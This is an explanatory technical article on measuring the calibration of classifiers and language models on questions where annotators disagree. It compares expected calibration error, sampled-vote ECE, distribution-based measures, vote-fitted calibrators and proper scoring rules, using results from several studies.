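# Benchmarking calibration on ambiguous and contested questions that have no single correct answer

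## What does calibration mean when a question has no single correct answer?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the standard example of a weather service, which is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Researchers test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the same way. They ask a model many questions, record how confident it is in each answer, and count how often the answers are right.

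The count requires every question to have one right answer, but many do not. A question may have two readings or a dozen equally good answers, or people may understand it and still disagree. It is then unclear what a stated probability should match, and researchers have proposed several options.

### Confidence, calibration and the expected calibration error

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to an answer. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), from how often the model gives the same answer when they repeat the question, or from a number the model states when asked how sure it is.

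Suppose the task has fixed options and the model picks the one it finds most probable. The model is calibrated if, among all answers it gives with confidence $c$, a share $c$ is correct:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ the correct one. Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

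$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For each of the $M$ bins, one takes the gap between the share of correct answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and weights it by the fraction of the $n$ predictions that fall in the bin. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. Ten invented predictions show the arithmetic, with bins 0.2 wide:

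| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.50 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.70 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.26. The model is overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. If we had put all ten predictions in a single bin, the average confidence would have been 0.76 and the accuracy 0.70, giving an ECE of only 0.06, because the overconfidence and underconfidence would have offset each other. ECE's dependence on binning is one of the most common complaints about the measure.

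A low ECE also does not make a model useful. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that sees ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad, and answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7. Its ECE is 0, though it cannot tell a cat from a toad. ECE also uses only the confidence of the top answer and ignores how the model spreads the remaining probability over the other options. This second limitation matters much more when people defend several of the options than when only one is right.

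### Votes instead of a single label

For language tasks, the correct answers in the table mostly come from people. Several annotators label each item, and the dataset's builders treat the majority label as correct. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts this practice for questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", on which annotators largely agree, but not for questions such as "Is this comment toxic?" Some disagreement on the latter is error caused by inattention, but much of it is what she calls human label variation, in which more than one label is plausible.

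Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. In the main task annotators read a context and a statement and decided whether the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One context describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators had chosen "definitely correct". Of the 100 new ones, 93 chose "neither". On another item, about a person gliding under a huge parachute who may or may not be "falling to safety", the new votes split 50 to 50. (Both come from a part of the collection that Nie and colleagues picked for low agreement, so they are not typical of such datasets.)

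The share of annotators who choose each answer is the item's vote distribution. Take a comment that 70 of 100 people label toxic and 30 label harmless. The vote distribution is (0.7, 0.3) and the majority label is "toxic". Entropy measures how spread out the votes are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = -(0.7 \log_2 0.7 + 0.3 \log_2 0.3) \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

Unanimous votes have an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. The headphones item, which split 93 to 7, has an entropy of about 0.37 bits.

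To compare a model's probabilities with the votes, one can use the total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation distance (TVD) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 70% of annotators vote "toxic" and 30% vote "harmless", a model that gives "toxic" a probability of 0.95 has a TVD of ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25 from the votes. Matching the annotators' entropy is easier than matching their distribution of votes, because a model that reverses the probabilities, giving 0.3 to "toxic" and 0.7 to "harmless", has the same entropy as the annotators but a TVD of 0.40.

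On this basis, *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) defines a second kind of calibration. A model is calibrated to human uncertainty on an item if the probability it gives each answer equals the probability that a person would choose it. This definition applies to a single item, whereas the ordinary one makes sense only for a collection of predictions. The two can conflict, and the paper shows that a model that reproduced the human votes perfectly would do badly on ECE.

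### Four reasons for uncertainty

A probability of 0.7 doesn't show why a model is uncertain. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, separate uncertainty due to gaps in a model's knowledge, ambiguous input and the existence of several valid answers, because each calls for a different response from the system. A fourth source is differences of judgement between people, which Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, trace to people's social backgrounds and points of view.

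**The model lacks knowledge.** "In what year did the library in my village open?" has one correct answer, but it may not have appeared in the model's training data. A well-calibrated model might give its best guess with 20% confidence, and about one in five of its guesses at that confidence would be correct. It could also look up the date or decline to answer.

**The question has several readings.** *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", where the answer can depend on the country. A single word can also be ambiguous, as in "I have a date", where "date" may mean a fruit, an appointment or a calendar day. The model should ask which reading the user means, or answer each reading separately with its own confidence. Giving only one date with 50% confidence would be a poor reply even if the number were defensible, because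 the user could not tell that the doubt was about the country.

**Several answers are correct.** Asked for an animal that lives in the desert, a model might give "camel" a probability of 0.4, "scorpion" 0.3 and "fennec fox" 0.2. The 0.4 is the chance that the model will name the camel, while the chance that "camel" is a correct answer is close to 1, so a well-calibrated reply names the camel without hedging. Goloburda and colleagues cite earlier work in which the probability of the top answer fell as the number of valid answers grew, while the total probability of the valid answers stayed stable. Anyone who treats the top probability as confidence will wrongly conclude that the model is unsure.

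**People disagree in judgement.** Baan and colleagues give the example "Should we have guns at home?" People understand the question the same way but answer it differently, depending on where they live and what they value. A well-calibrated reply says which population it describes and estimates the share holding each view as accurately as it can, rather than presenting one verdict as 95% likely to be correct. Whether a model should match that division of opinion is disputed.

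Real questions mix these cases. Goloburda and colleagues built their dataset by writing three versions of each multi-answer question: one narrowed to a single answer, one that accepts any valid answer, and one without the context needed to answer it. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers, but a model may still be unable to give either. A split vote can also have more than one cause. The 50–50 split over the parachute may come from two readings of "falling" or from different standards for calling something definitely correct, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

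### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The technical literature usually uses two categories instead of four. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek *episteme* (knowledge), comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so more data or better training can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea* (dice), is inherent in the data or the task, so further learning cannot remove it.

A missing fact about a village library fits the epistemic category well, but the other cases fit badly. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) classes prompt ambiguity as inherently aleatoric because even a perfect model could not resolve it. But a chatbot can ask what the user meant. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that supposedly irreducible uncertainty then becomes reducible, and may become irreducible again once the conversation ends.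 Experiments in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) support treating the cases separately. Clarifying the question greatly lowered uncertainty when the question was ambiguous but had little effect when knowledge was missing.

Multi-answer questions are usually classed as aleatoric too, though the fact that both camels and scorpions live in deserts involves no noise. Contested questions are also put in this category, although the term wrongly implies that their uncertainty can't be reduced. Stricter guidelines can reduce disagreement among annotators, as Baan and colleagues note, and information about who is answering may narrow the range of likely answers. They conclude that the source of an uncertainty is separate from whether it can be reduced, and that the aleatoric–epistemic distinction conflates the two.

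More fundamentally, specialists do not agree on what the terms mean. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no process down to two hypotheses, that it always produces yes or that it always produces no. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it depends on how many remain. They still find the terms useful for conveying a rough intention, provided that authors define them. For contested and ambiguous questions, it is safer to name the source of uncertainty directly.

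### Two quantities a benchmark can ask for

A model might label the earlier comment, which 70 of 100 people call toxic, as "toxic". If "right" means agreeing with the majority, a model familiar with such comments could reasonably be 95% confident that its label is right. If it is asked what share of people would call the comment toxic, the good answer is 70%. A well-informed model could give both figures, because they are probabilities of different events.

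Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, show how easily two readings of a model's probabilities get confused. Researchers often explain calibration by saying that an event with a stated probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time. The event may be that the model's prediction is correct, or that a person picks the label. Most classifiers produce just one set of probabilities, which some researchers read the first way and others the second. When such a model divides its probability evenly over all the options, the even split may reflect disagreement among people or the model's lack of knowledge.

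Baan and colleagues propose using a model's output probabilities to represent the variation among people and estimating the risk of error separately, for instance with a module trained to predict mistakes. With a chatbot, one can instead ask for either estimate in words. Its written estimate of how people's answers would be distributed is called a verbalised distribution.

The appropriate quantity depends on the question. For the library date, only the chance of being right makes sense. The same is true for the desert animal, once we count every valid answer as right. An ambiguous question needs a probability of being right for each reading, and perhaps also an estimate of which reading the user meant. For a contested question, we can check an estimate of how people would divide against their actual answers, but "right" has no agreed meaning until somebody supplies a standard.

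### Base models and post-training

How a model spreads its probability depends partly on how its developers trained it. They start with a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Such a model continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that it may well follow a quiz question with another quiz question, because quiz questions tend to come in lists in its training data.

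Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three methods. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer, usually using a second model that predicts their preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces that second model with a check of the answer, such as whether a mathematical result matches the known solution.

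Text written by many people contains many opinions on a divided question, and pretraining rewards a base model for giving each continuation roughly the probability with which it occurs. RLHF and RLVR instead reward whole responses for being preferred or correct, and neither reward by itself trains the model to keep its probabilities in line with how often people hold each view.

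## Why does the usual calibration test fail when people disagree?

Suppose a benchmark contains a hundred comments, and 70% of people would label each of them toxic. A forecaster that gives "toxic" a probability of 0.7 every time matches that share exactly. But the benchmark keeps only the majority label, so "toxic" counts as the correct answer for all hundred comments. The forecaster is then right 100% of the time with 70% confidence, which gives it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30.

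In their 2022 paper, Baan and colleagues turn this mismatch into a general argument. Their example is an oracle, a forecaster that matches the vote distribution on every item and so is perfectly calibrated to human uncertainty. It fails the usual test for these reasons:

1. On every item, the oracle's top answer is the one with the most votes.
2. The benchmark's correct answer is also the one with the most votes, so the oracle's accuracy is 1 in every bin.
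3. The oracle's confidence is the majority's share of the votes, which is below 1 whenever anyone dissents.
4. Accuracy therefore exceeds confidence on every divided item, and ECE is above zero.

Since the oracle is never wrong, its errors all run in the same direction and cannot cancel, whatever bins one chooses. Its ECE is simply the average share of voters outside the majority:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{oracle}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - \max_k \pi_k(x_i)\bigr)$$

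Here $\pi_k(x_i)$ is the share of people who choose answer $k$ on item $x_i$. The more people disagree, the higher the oracle's ECE. To reach an ECE of zero, it would have to assign probability 1 to one answer on every item, even one on which people split 51 to 49.

Refining the averaging cannot remove the conflict when people disagree, because the label causes it. The conflict disappears when everyone agrees, because the oracle then assigns 100% confidence and is always right.

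### Temperature scaling

Baan and colleagues also wanted to know what happens when researchers improve a model's ECE on divided items. The most common way of doing so is temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities after training. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each option and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the conversion:

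$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. With $T = 2$, for example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Researchers normally choose the $T$ that makes the majority labels on a set of held-out items most probable.

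### Three measures for single items

As a replacement for ECE, Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model with the voters item by item. They define three measures:

- **Entropy error** is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the votes. A negative value means that the model is more decided than the voters, and a positive value that it is less decided.
- **Ranking score** is the share of items on which the model puts all the options in the same order as the voters do. This is stricter than accuracy, which looks only at the top option.
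- **Distribution error** is the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's probabilities and the vote distribution.

Suppose 60% of people choose the first of three options, 30% the second and 10% the third, while a model assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The entropy error is zero and the top answer is correct, but the model reverses the order of the second and third options, and the distribution error is 0.2. Of the three measures, only the distribution error is zero exactly when the model matches the votes, so Baan and colleagues consider it the most informative.

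None of these measures requires bins, and the entropy and distribution errors can be computed for each item. A researcher can therefore see how the errors vary across a dataset, which a single ECE figure does not show.

### The test on ChaosNLI

Baan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, the collection by Nie and colleagues with 100 votes per item. They took the roughly 1,500 items whose sentences come from SNLI, an older dataset for the same task, and tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained on SNLI's ordinary labels. They then applied temperature scaling with $T = 2.0$, the value that gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves. Choosing the temperature on the test items is normally forbidden, but here it shows the most that scaling could achieve.

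| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, scaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Mean distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three, and its score of 0.25 means the majority held about 75% of the votes on average. A popular refinement of ECE that averages over each answer option separately puts the three in the same order (16% for the oracle, 10% for RoBERTa and 5% after scaling).

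Scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the mean distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Even with a nearly perfect ECE, the model still misplaced 22% of its probability on the average item. On these figures, ECE can't replace a direct comparison with the votes, although an earlier paper had suggested it could.

So little changed because scaling reduced both the number of items on which RoBERTa was badly wrong about the votes and the number on which it had been almost exactly right. ChaosNLI contains items on which people agree and items on which they don't. All 100 annotators agreed that a man running a marathon is a man running, but they split 35, 31 and 34 over whether a woman who "crafts a design on a loom" is sewing. A single temperature lowers the top probability on both kinds of item. The typical entropy error went from −0.26 to +0.12, which means RoBERTa's predictions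 went from less spread out than the annotators' votes to more spread out. RoBERTa also began to give noticeable probability to the third option, which people rarely choose on most items.

A score of 0.22 needs a human baseline for comparison, because even a second panel of people wouldn't reproduce the first panel's votes exactly. To get a realistic target, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated their shares as a forecast, then repeated this with another draw. The two human forecasts had almost identical spreads of distribution error over the dataset, with a TVD of 0.022 between the spreads. The TVD between the human forecast's spread and RoBERTa's was 0.500, and scaling reduced it only to 0.454.

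This measure slightly understates the human panels' error, because their 20 votes are among the 100 that serve as the reference. But on an item that splits 70 to 30, the expected error of 20 votes is only 0.07 or 0.08 whether or not they are part of the reference, so the overlap cannot explain the difference from RoBERTa. A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes from one small model and one adjustment method, in what Baan and colleagues call a preliminary analysis.

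### Changing the label and keeping ECE

If the fault is in the label, one can also keep ECE and replace the label. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, do this by drawing one vote at random from each item's vote distribution and treating it as the correct answer. They compute ECE against these sampled labels with 15 bins, repeat the draw 100 times and average the results. A model is calibrated in this sense if

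$$P(\tilde{Y} = \hat{y} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $\tilde{Y}$ is the sampled vote. In other words, when the model is 70% confident, a randomly chosen annotator should agree with it 70% of the time. Tao and colleagues call the score "true-label ECE", though no single vote is the true one, and "sampled-vote ECE" is a clearer name.

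Using one sampled vote per comment as the label resolves the objection about the oracle. If a hundred comments each split 70 to 30 in favor of "toxic", about 70 of the sampled votes will be "toxic", which matches the oracle's confidence of 0.7. The oracle's expected calibration gap is also zero for any other split.

A small artificial example in the paper shows how much the two versions of ECE can differ. Tao and colleagues generated points on a plane in three clusters. Everyone agrees on the labels in the two outer clusters, while votes on the middle cluster split 70 to 30, so its majority label is always the same. They trained a small neural network and then applied temperature scaling, using majority labels for both. Majority-label ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but sampled-vote ECE rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

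The chosen temperature was 0.62, which sharpened the network's probabilities. The network had been slightly underconfident when judged by majority labels, so scaling made it more confident on all three clusters. It should have become less confident on the middle cluster, where 30% of people disagree with the majority. Two other standard methods gave almost the same sampled-vote ECE, at 9.70% for Platt scaling, which adjusts each option's logit separately, and 9.65% for histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. All three methods lowered majority-label ECE, so a researcher who looked only at that measure would have reported an improvement.

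### Why majority labels give too low a temperature

Tao and colleagues prove two propositions about the failure, both under simplifying assumptions and both about individual items rather than ECE as a whole.

One proposition concerns the direction of the error. If the majority label is the same option for every item in a group, a share $q < 1$ of people choose that option, and the model already gives it a probability above $q$, then temperature scaling on majority labels selects a lower temperature than scaling on the full votes.

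A two-option item shows why. Say that people split 70 to 30 and the model gives the majority answer a probability $p$ of 0.9. With the majority label as the target, the loss to minimise is $-\log p$. It keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1, so a lower temperature is always better on this item. With the votes as the target, the loss is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.7$, and a temperature of about 2.6 is needed to bring 0.9 down to 0.7. In majority-label scaling, only the items on which the model's top answer differs from the majority label keep the temperature from falling further. The temperature therefore reflects how often the model misses the majority, and contains no information about how divided people were on the items it got right. In one of the experiments on photographs, the two targets gave temperatures of 2.03 and 3.18.

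The other proposition is that the error grows with disagreement. Tao and colleagues measure the error on an item as the difference between the model's confidence in its answer and the share of people who choose that answer. They assume that the model's confidence is roughly the same whether or not people agree, and that the majority's share falls as the entropy of the votes rises. Under these assumptions, the expected error never decreases as entropy rises. Temperature-scaled photograph classifiers fit this pattern, with an error of about 2% on nearly unanimous images and about 18% on the images that divided people most. On ChaosNLI, the error was between 19% and 25% at every level of disagreement.

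This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The pattern would not appear if the model's confidence fell in step with the majority's share. The proof also assumes that the model's confidence is above the majority's share, which is impossible on unanimous items. A model with 80% confidence on every item is 20 points off when people are unanimous and exactly right when they split 80 to 20.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied how people grade the severity of cyberbullying. It scored models with the Brier score, here the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. The models were trained on votes and seldom came close to certainty, so they did worst on unanimous comments (0.32 to 0.34) and best on comments where five annotators split 3 to 2 (0.06 to 0.07). Disagreement is thus the main source of error only for overconfident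 models, which training on majority labels usually produces.

### Calibrators fitted to votes

The practical remedy is to fit the adjustment to votes instead of majority labels, without retraining the model. Tao and colleagues test several such calibrators:

| Calibrator | What it adjusts | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-label temperature scaling | One temperature for all items | All votes |
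| Monte Carlo temperature scaling | One temperature for all items | One or more random votes per item |
| Vector scaling | One temperature per answer option | All votes |
| SoftPlatt | A multiplier and an offset per option | All votes |
| Dirichlet-Soft | A matrix and offsets that also let one option's logit affect another's probability | All votes |
| IR-Soft (isotonic regression) | A step function from the top probability to the average vote share | All votes |
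| Label-smooth temperature scaling | One temperature for all items | Majority labels only |

Most of these methods minimise the difference between the model's probabilities and the vote distribution, using cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule. They differ mainly in flexibility. For three answer options, temperature scaling fits one parameter and Dirichlet-Soft fits twelve.

Label-smooth temperature scaling has no votes to fit to, so it estimates how much people disagree from the model's own confidence. If the model's average confidence in the majority label is 80%, the method treats the remaining 20% as disagreement. It spreads that 20% evenly over all options on every item and fits a temperature to the result.

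Tao and colleagues ran the two tests with real votes on ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 votes each. In both, they fitted the calibrators on half the items and tested them on the other half. The table gives sampled-vote ECE in per cent for two image classifiers (ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16) and two language models (RoBERTa-Large and DeBERTa-v3).

| Adjustment | CIFAR-10H, ResNet | CIFAR-10H, ViT | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | ChaosNLI, DeBERTa |
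|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Dirichlet, majority labels | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
| Temperature, label-smooth | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |
| Temperature, one vote per item | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Temperature, all votes | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Dirichlet-Soft, all votes | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
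| IR-Soft, all votes | 0.72 | 0.91 | 2.65 | 2.15 |

Changing the target while keeping a single temperature reduced ECE by about two thirds or more in every column. More calibration data did not help majority-label scaling, so its remaining error comes from the target rather than too few items. Scores on ChaosNLI varied by roughly half a point between random splits, much less than the difference between the two targets.

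Majority-label scaling made calibration worse in the artificial example, but on real data it lowered sampled-vote ECE in all four columns. The models had started out so overconfident that even the wrong target moved them in the right direction, though scaling didn't reduce their confidence enough.

Even a perfect forecaster would not score zero on a finite test set. The sampled votes in each bin will differ slightly from the expected share by chance, and these differences can't cancel out because the measure takes their absolute values. For the roughly 1,550 ChaosNLI test items, spread over ten bins, a rough calculation gives a minimum error of 2 to 3 percentage points. The best ChaosNLI scores in the table may therefore be near this minimum, and the differences between them probably mean little.

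Tao and colleagues ran the same comparison with synthetic votes on two sets of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, and vote-fitted calibrators again did better. They used synthetic votes because no public record exists of how several dermatologists judged each image. For ISIC, they simulated nine dermatologists using a table of typical confusions. A simulated dermatologist shown a melanoma, for instance, labels it "melanoma" 73% of the time and "mole" 14% of the time. These probabilities are the same for every melanoma, whether it is a textbook case or a borderline one. The results therefore show that the calibrators can recover a known average rate of disagreement, but they provide no evidence about which images real doctors disagree on.

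### One vote per item

Calibrating with one random vote per item worked about as well as using all the votes. On CIFAR-10H with ResNet-50, the average ECE was 1.53% over repeated runs with a single vote and 1.51% with the full distribution. The difference stayed within 0.6 percentage points in all eight combinations of dataset and model, including those with synthetic votes.

One vote per item can be enough to fit a temperature, even though it reveals almost nothing about how people divide on that item. A temperature is a single number estimated from thousands of items, and over that many items random votes reproduce the overall rate of dissent. If 70% of people choose the majority answer, about 70% of the votes will agree with it, whereas the majority label would agree every time. The vote must therefore come from a randomly chosen annotator. A label that a team has reconciled or an expert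 has corrected would bring back the original problem.

Bisharat and colleagues confirm this with real votes on cyberbullying. They fitted a twelve-number adjustment to 9,553 Instagram comments, each with five severity labels. The adjustment reached a Brier score of 0.146 when fitted to one label per comment, and practically the same score when fitted to all five. They point out that measuring how well a model matches the votes on each comment still requires several votes per comment.

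Their results give less support to the claim that the target matters most. The unadjusted model had a Brier score of 0.294, and no model could be expected to score below about 0.069, because five votes are only a sample of opinion. Temperature scaling with majority labels alone reached 0.182, closing half of that gap. A more flexible kind of adjustment reached 0.164 when fitted to majority labels and 0.144 when fitted to votes. On two further datasets, of irony and of abusive messages to chatbots, using votes gave no improvement over temperature scaling with majority labels.

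The table from Tao and colleagues shows a similar split. On ChaosNLI with RoBERTa, majority-label scaling achieved 70% of the ECE reduction that vote-fitted scaling did. On CIFAR-10H with ResNet-50, it achieved only 20%. Much of the error on divided items can be ordinary overconfidence, which majority labels can reveal because the model often misses the majority answer. Votes add most when the model nearly always predicts the majority answer, because majority labels then give almost no reason to lower its confidence. This was the case for the two image classifiers, which had accuracies of 97% and 98%.

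### What the repaired ECE cannot detect

Sampled-vote ECE still compares averages over groups of items, and errors within a group can cancel. Suppose that on half the items people divide 90 to 10, and on the other half 60 to 40. A model picks the majority answer every time and always says 75%. All its predictions fall in one bin, where the expected agreement with a random voter is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 0.75$$

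Its confidence is also 0.75, so its expected gap is zero. Yet the model is 15 percentage points off on every single item and has no idea which questions people find hard. Here is how it compares with the oracle on the measures discussed so far, leaving sampling error aside:

| Measure | Oracle | Model that always says 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Majority-label ECE | 0.25 | 0.25 |
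| Sampled-vote ECE | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ranking score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute entropy error (bits) | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Mean distribution error | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Only the entropy and distribution errors distinguish the oracle from the constant 75% prediction. Someone who wants to send disputed comments to a human moderator can use the oracle's probabilities to find them, but not a constant 75%, which is the same for every comment.

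This also happens with real data. In experiments by Tao and colleagues on CIFAR-10H with ResNet-50, IR-Soft had the lowest sampled-vote ECE, at 0.72%. Majority-label temperature scaling had an ECE six times as high but a better Brier score, 0.112 compared with 0.115 for IR-Soft. The same reversal occurred with both language models on ChaosNLI. IR-Soft corrects the average confidence at each level but doesn't learn how people's answers are distributed over the other options, so it can have a very low ECE while the full set of probabilities gets worse.

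ECE and Brier score also give different results for flexible calibrators. Tao and colleagues conclude that extra flexibility doesn't help when the target is wrong, and by ECE, Dirichlet scaling fitted to majority labels is worse than plain temperature scaling in all four columns. By Brier score, however, it is slightly better on ChaosNLI (0.535 against 0.537 for RoBERTa, and 0.539 against 0.549 for DeBERTa). The more flexible majority-label adjustment in the cyberbullying study also improved the Brier score. Flexibility is therefore more useful than the ECE figures suggest, but the results still support fitting to votes, because vote-fitted Dirichlet scaling beats both temperature scaling and the majority-label Dirichlet version on either measure.

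### Abandoning ECE or changing its label

Baan and colleagues want researchers to stop using ECE on questions that divide people. Tao and colleagues accept the criticism of majority labels but still use ECE, arguing that it captures the experience of a user who checks a model's answer against one person's judgement. They report it alongside scores that compare the full distributions.

Sampled-vote ECE has a practical advantage over distribution error because it needs only one random vote per test item, which far more datasets could supply. Measuring distribution error reliably takes many votes on every item, since a handful gives a poor picture of how people divide. Sampled-vote ECE is also easy to interpret. It tests whether, when a model says 80%, another person would agree with it 80% of the time.

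But the 75% model does perfectly on that question without having any information about individual items. A high sampled-vote ECE is good evidence that a model is overconfident or underconfident overall, but a model can get a low one without identifying where people disagree. When each item has many votes, researchers should base their main claim on the distribution error and use sampled-vote ECE as a quick check on the average. When each item has only one vote, they can report sampled-vote ECE as long as they don't present it as proof that the model has captured human disagreement.

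Majority-label ECE is still useful, but only for models whose confidence is meant as the probability of matching the majority label. The oracle fails this test because its probabilities instead describe how people's labels are split.

Votes can also be the wrong target when a question has one correct answer and annotators make mistakes. Hanada and Futami (2026) examined this case in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, using photographs of either an animal or a vehicle, each with three votes and a separate reference label. Adjusting a classifier to the average votes lowered its ECE against the votes from 2.8% to about 0.5%, but raised its ECE against the reference labels. People who mistake a deer for a truck in a blurry picture are making an error rather than expressing another valid opinion, and a model that matches their error rate becomes less reliable about what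 the picture shows. Hanada and Futami propose estimating how often each annotator errs and correcting for it, which assumes that a correct answer exists. There may be no correct answer about how severe an insult is, and the same correction would then erase the disagreement that Baan and colleagues want models to reproduce.

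## Which scores work when the reference is a spread of answers?

Several scores compare a model's probabilities directly with people's votes, and they can rank the same two models differently. Some also give better results to a model that overstates how much people agree, especially when each item has only a few votes.

Below, $\pi_k$ is the unobserved share of the whole population that would choose answer $k$, $s_k$ is the share of the $m$ voters who chose it, and $q_k$ is the probability the model gives it. If the voters are a random sample of the population, a score is proper when no forecast has a better expected score than $q = \pi$, and strictly proper when every other forecast has a worse one. Under an improper score, a model can improve its expected score by reporting something other than the true shares.

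### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares:

$$B(q, s) = \sum_k (q_k - s_k)^2$$

The squared-error score runs from 0 for an exact match to 2 when the model is certain of one answer and everyone chose another. Some papers divide by the number of options, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Because errors are squared, one large error adds more to the total than several small ones of the same combined size. On two-option items, one forecast that is off by 0.4 adds 0.32, while four forecasts that are each off by 0.1 add 0.08 together.

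The Brier score is strictly proper for any number of votes, as a derivation further down shows. Its main weakness is that it ignores the order of the options. If everyone rates a comment "harmless", a model certain of "mildly offensive" scores 2, the same as a model certain of "extremely offensive". The log score, total variation distance (TVD) and Jensen-Shannon divergence also ignore the order.

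The log score looks only at the probabilities the model gave to the answers people chose. It is the average of $-\log_2 q_k$ over the votes:

$$L(q, s) = -\sum_k s_k \log_2 q_k$$

Its expected value has two parts:

$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log_2 q_k = H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \sum_k \pi_k \log_2 \frac{\pi_k}{q_k}$$

The expected log loss is $H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$, where $\pi$ is the distribution of people's answers and $q$ is the model's. The entropy $H(\pi)$ does not depend on the model, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero only when $q = \pi$. The log score is therefore strictly proper, and it ranks models in the same order as their KL divergence from the votes. Tao and colleagues use this identity to justify fitting their calibrators to votes. They add that a proper score guarantees the right target but not that a model can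 reach it, since a single temperature can rarely reproduce the votes on every item.

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. If people's votes split 70 to 30 and a model predicts 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.22 bits with the votes first and 0.17 bits with the model first. Only the version with the votes first corresponds to the log score.

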